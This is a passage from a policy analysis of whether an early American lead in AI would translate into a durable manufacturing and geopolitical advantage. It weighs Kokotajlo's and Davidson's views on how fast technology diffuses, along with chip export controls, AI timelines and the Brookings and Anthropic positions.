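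The complementarity that weakens an American monopoly also helps such a coalition, because AI that raises German and Japanese output strengthens the side with 41 per cent of manufacturing. Keeping the best AI inside the United States would protect the technology better but leave American industry alone against a rival about three times its size.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks technology would spread too slowly to matter. According to a summary of an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo expects physical infrastructure to become the main bottleneck once AGI exists, and a rapid economic transformation to overcome it.

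Engineers elsewhere would still need months to take apart an imported robot and learn to make it. If the leader's technology were advancing at a hundred times the normal pace, it would make fifty years of ordinary progress in six months, and the copy would be obsolete before anyone built it. Spies would also learn less, because AI systems would hold most of the secrets that people hold now.

Davidson answers that the followers would have good AI too, some of it bought from American companies, and that copying a finished product is easier than inventing it. But Davidson accepts that while AI is improving fastest, AI six months behind could be far too weak to keep up. That burst of progress would have to end at some point, and the followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's. The outcome depends on how much of the world's useful industry the leader has built by then.

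The dispute therefore depends on how quickly factories can multiply. If they can double every month or two from the start, Kokotajlo is probably right, and a lead of six months could be decisive even for a fairly small country. If the first doubling takes about four years, as in *Part 2*, followers have time to catch up. The slower path seems more likely at first, because construction crews and machine tools are scarce now and AI can't copy them the way it can copy software. Growth could still accelerate later, which would favour whoever was ahead when the acceleration began.

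Companies such as ASML could also slow the leader. If one country had AGI and a rival was six months behind, ASML could refuse a bad offer from the leader and wait for the rival's. Kokotajlo expects a sufficiently advanced AI to get around this, for example by outbidding ASML for its suppliers, but building ASML's machines from scratch would probably take many months.

Chip controls affect the race between inventing and copying by leaving Chinese engineers with less AI labour for reverse-engineering products. They do not slow German engineers, who can buy all the AI they want. The controls are therefore better suited to keeping an alliance ahead of China than to keeping the United States ahead of everyone.

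A country with a temporary lead could make it last by claiming most of the solar system's energy and materials, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Davidson and Avi Parrack discuss whether the United States could use space to make up for China pulling ahead on earth. They say SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service.

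A much larger economy would not necessarily let its government dictate to others. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's nuclear weapons stop the United States from imposing its will. That might change if the leading country's technology became good enough to destroy or intercept those weapons, but this would require a far bigger lead than winning a manufacturing contest does.

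### What carries a lead through a wait

When both countries are waiting for robots, the country that leads in AI keeps more of its lead the more AI speeds up the remaining work on robots. In the earlier case, both countries expect robots in 2032, and AI arrives in 2028 in the United States and in 2030 in China. Suppose AI doubles the speed of the remaining work by designing better gearboxes and planning construction. The United States then does four years' work in two and has robots in 2030. China does its remaining two years' work in one and has robots in 2031. The two-year lead in AI becomes a one-year lead in production. If AI speeds up the work by only a third, the production lead is six months.

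Better AI models can preserve more of a chip lead, because a country that gets capable AI first can use it for AI research, which needs few machines, while it waits for other inputs. If that research produces AI that can train robots largely in simulation, the wait becomes shorter, especially for the leader.

Revenue also helps, because AI companies can sell software abroad during the wait and spend the proceeds on robot factories. *Part 2* includes a simple model of an automated sector that grows on its own after receiving investment from the rest of the economy. Total output doubles in about five years if the sector receives 13 per cent of GDP a year, and in about 12 years if it receives 0.1 per cent. The larger investment is 130 times the smaller, or about seven doublings, and it saves seven years, so each doubling saves about a year. That gain would be useful to a country that can outspend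 its rival two to one, but it wouldn't make up for several lost years.

### What wastes it

A chip installed in 2028 with a five-year working life has one year left in 2032. According to Davidson and Hadshar, the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a company that waited until 2032 could buy the same capacity for a quarter of the price. A country that accumulates chips for factories that don't exist yet wastes much of the money, unless it uses the chips for research or software in the meantime.

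More efficient algorithms also help the rival reach any fixed level of AI labour. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles at least once a year. At that rate, a rival with the same algorithms and a seventh of the leader's chips would need less than three years to run as much AI labour as the leader could at the start. The leader would still have seven times as much as the rival, but outside software and research the surplus would be worth little if both countries already had enough AI to keep their robots in use.

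Copying can erase a lead in model quality. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to about two or three, even as the United States tightened its chip controls. It concludes that withholding computing power can't keep a rival's models behind. The evidence covers only model quality, not how many copies each country can run, but it suggests that a lead in quality would not by itself last through a four-year wait.

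China could also use the wait to make more chips. BCG Henderson Institute (2026) says China is closing the gap in computing power, though the estimates of Huawei's output described earlier suggest that its chip production will catch up slowly, if at all, before 2030. China will probably still be short of chips if robots arrive in 2029, but it may have its own EUV machines if they arrive in 2035.

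### AI timelines and the value of controls

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) argues that chip controls are worth less if superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, is far off. If it were a few years away and needed the best American chips, even a short delay for China could give the United States a permanent advantage. If it is distant, the commentary argues, the controls mainly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips replace American ones.

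Brookings started from *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman. The essay asks whether AI will accelerate or plateau, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Brookings answered that progress had slowed to modest gains on some tests, and pointed to GLM-5, a capable coding model that Zhipu built entirely with Chinese chips.

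Progress since February has made the first of those claims outdated. By August, according to Binder, AI systems were proving results on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading companies had largely stopped writing their own code. The US government had also briefly put export controls on an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, because it was so good at hacking. GLM-5 is better evidence, but one good model doesn't show that China has enough chips to run it widely.

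Anthropic's *2028* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the United States and its allies have only a limited time to secure their lead. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it gains from controls on their chips.

For work that needs few physical inputs, Brookings is right about the direction of the effect. If AI that can automate AI research or break into power grids is close, a two-year delay matters a lot, and the United States would benefit as soon as its own AI arrived. For factories, the effect can be the opposite. In the next table, both countries get robots in 2032, and only the controls delay the rival's AI.

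| American AI arrives | Rival's delay | Rival's AI arrives | American lead in factory growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 2 years | 2030 | None |
| 2031 | 2 years | 2033 | 1 year |
| 2034 | 2 years | 2036 | 2 years |
| 2034 | 6 months, because the rival makes good chips | Mid-2034 | 6 months |

If AI arrives before the robots, China has time to get it too while everyone waits for them, and export controls give no advantage in manufacturing. The controls help most if AI arrives after the robots but before China can make good chips in quantity. If AI arrives very late, Brookings' conclusion holds again, though more because of Chinese chip production than because of any plateau in AI.

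Nobody knows which row is closest. A government that withholds a chip this year can still allow sales of a similar one next year, but it can't take back chips already sold. That favours keeping the controls while the dates are uncertain, although some of the Chinese customers Nvidia loses to Huawei in the meantime may never return.
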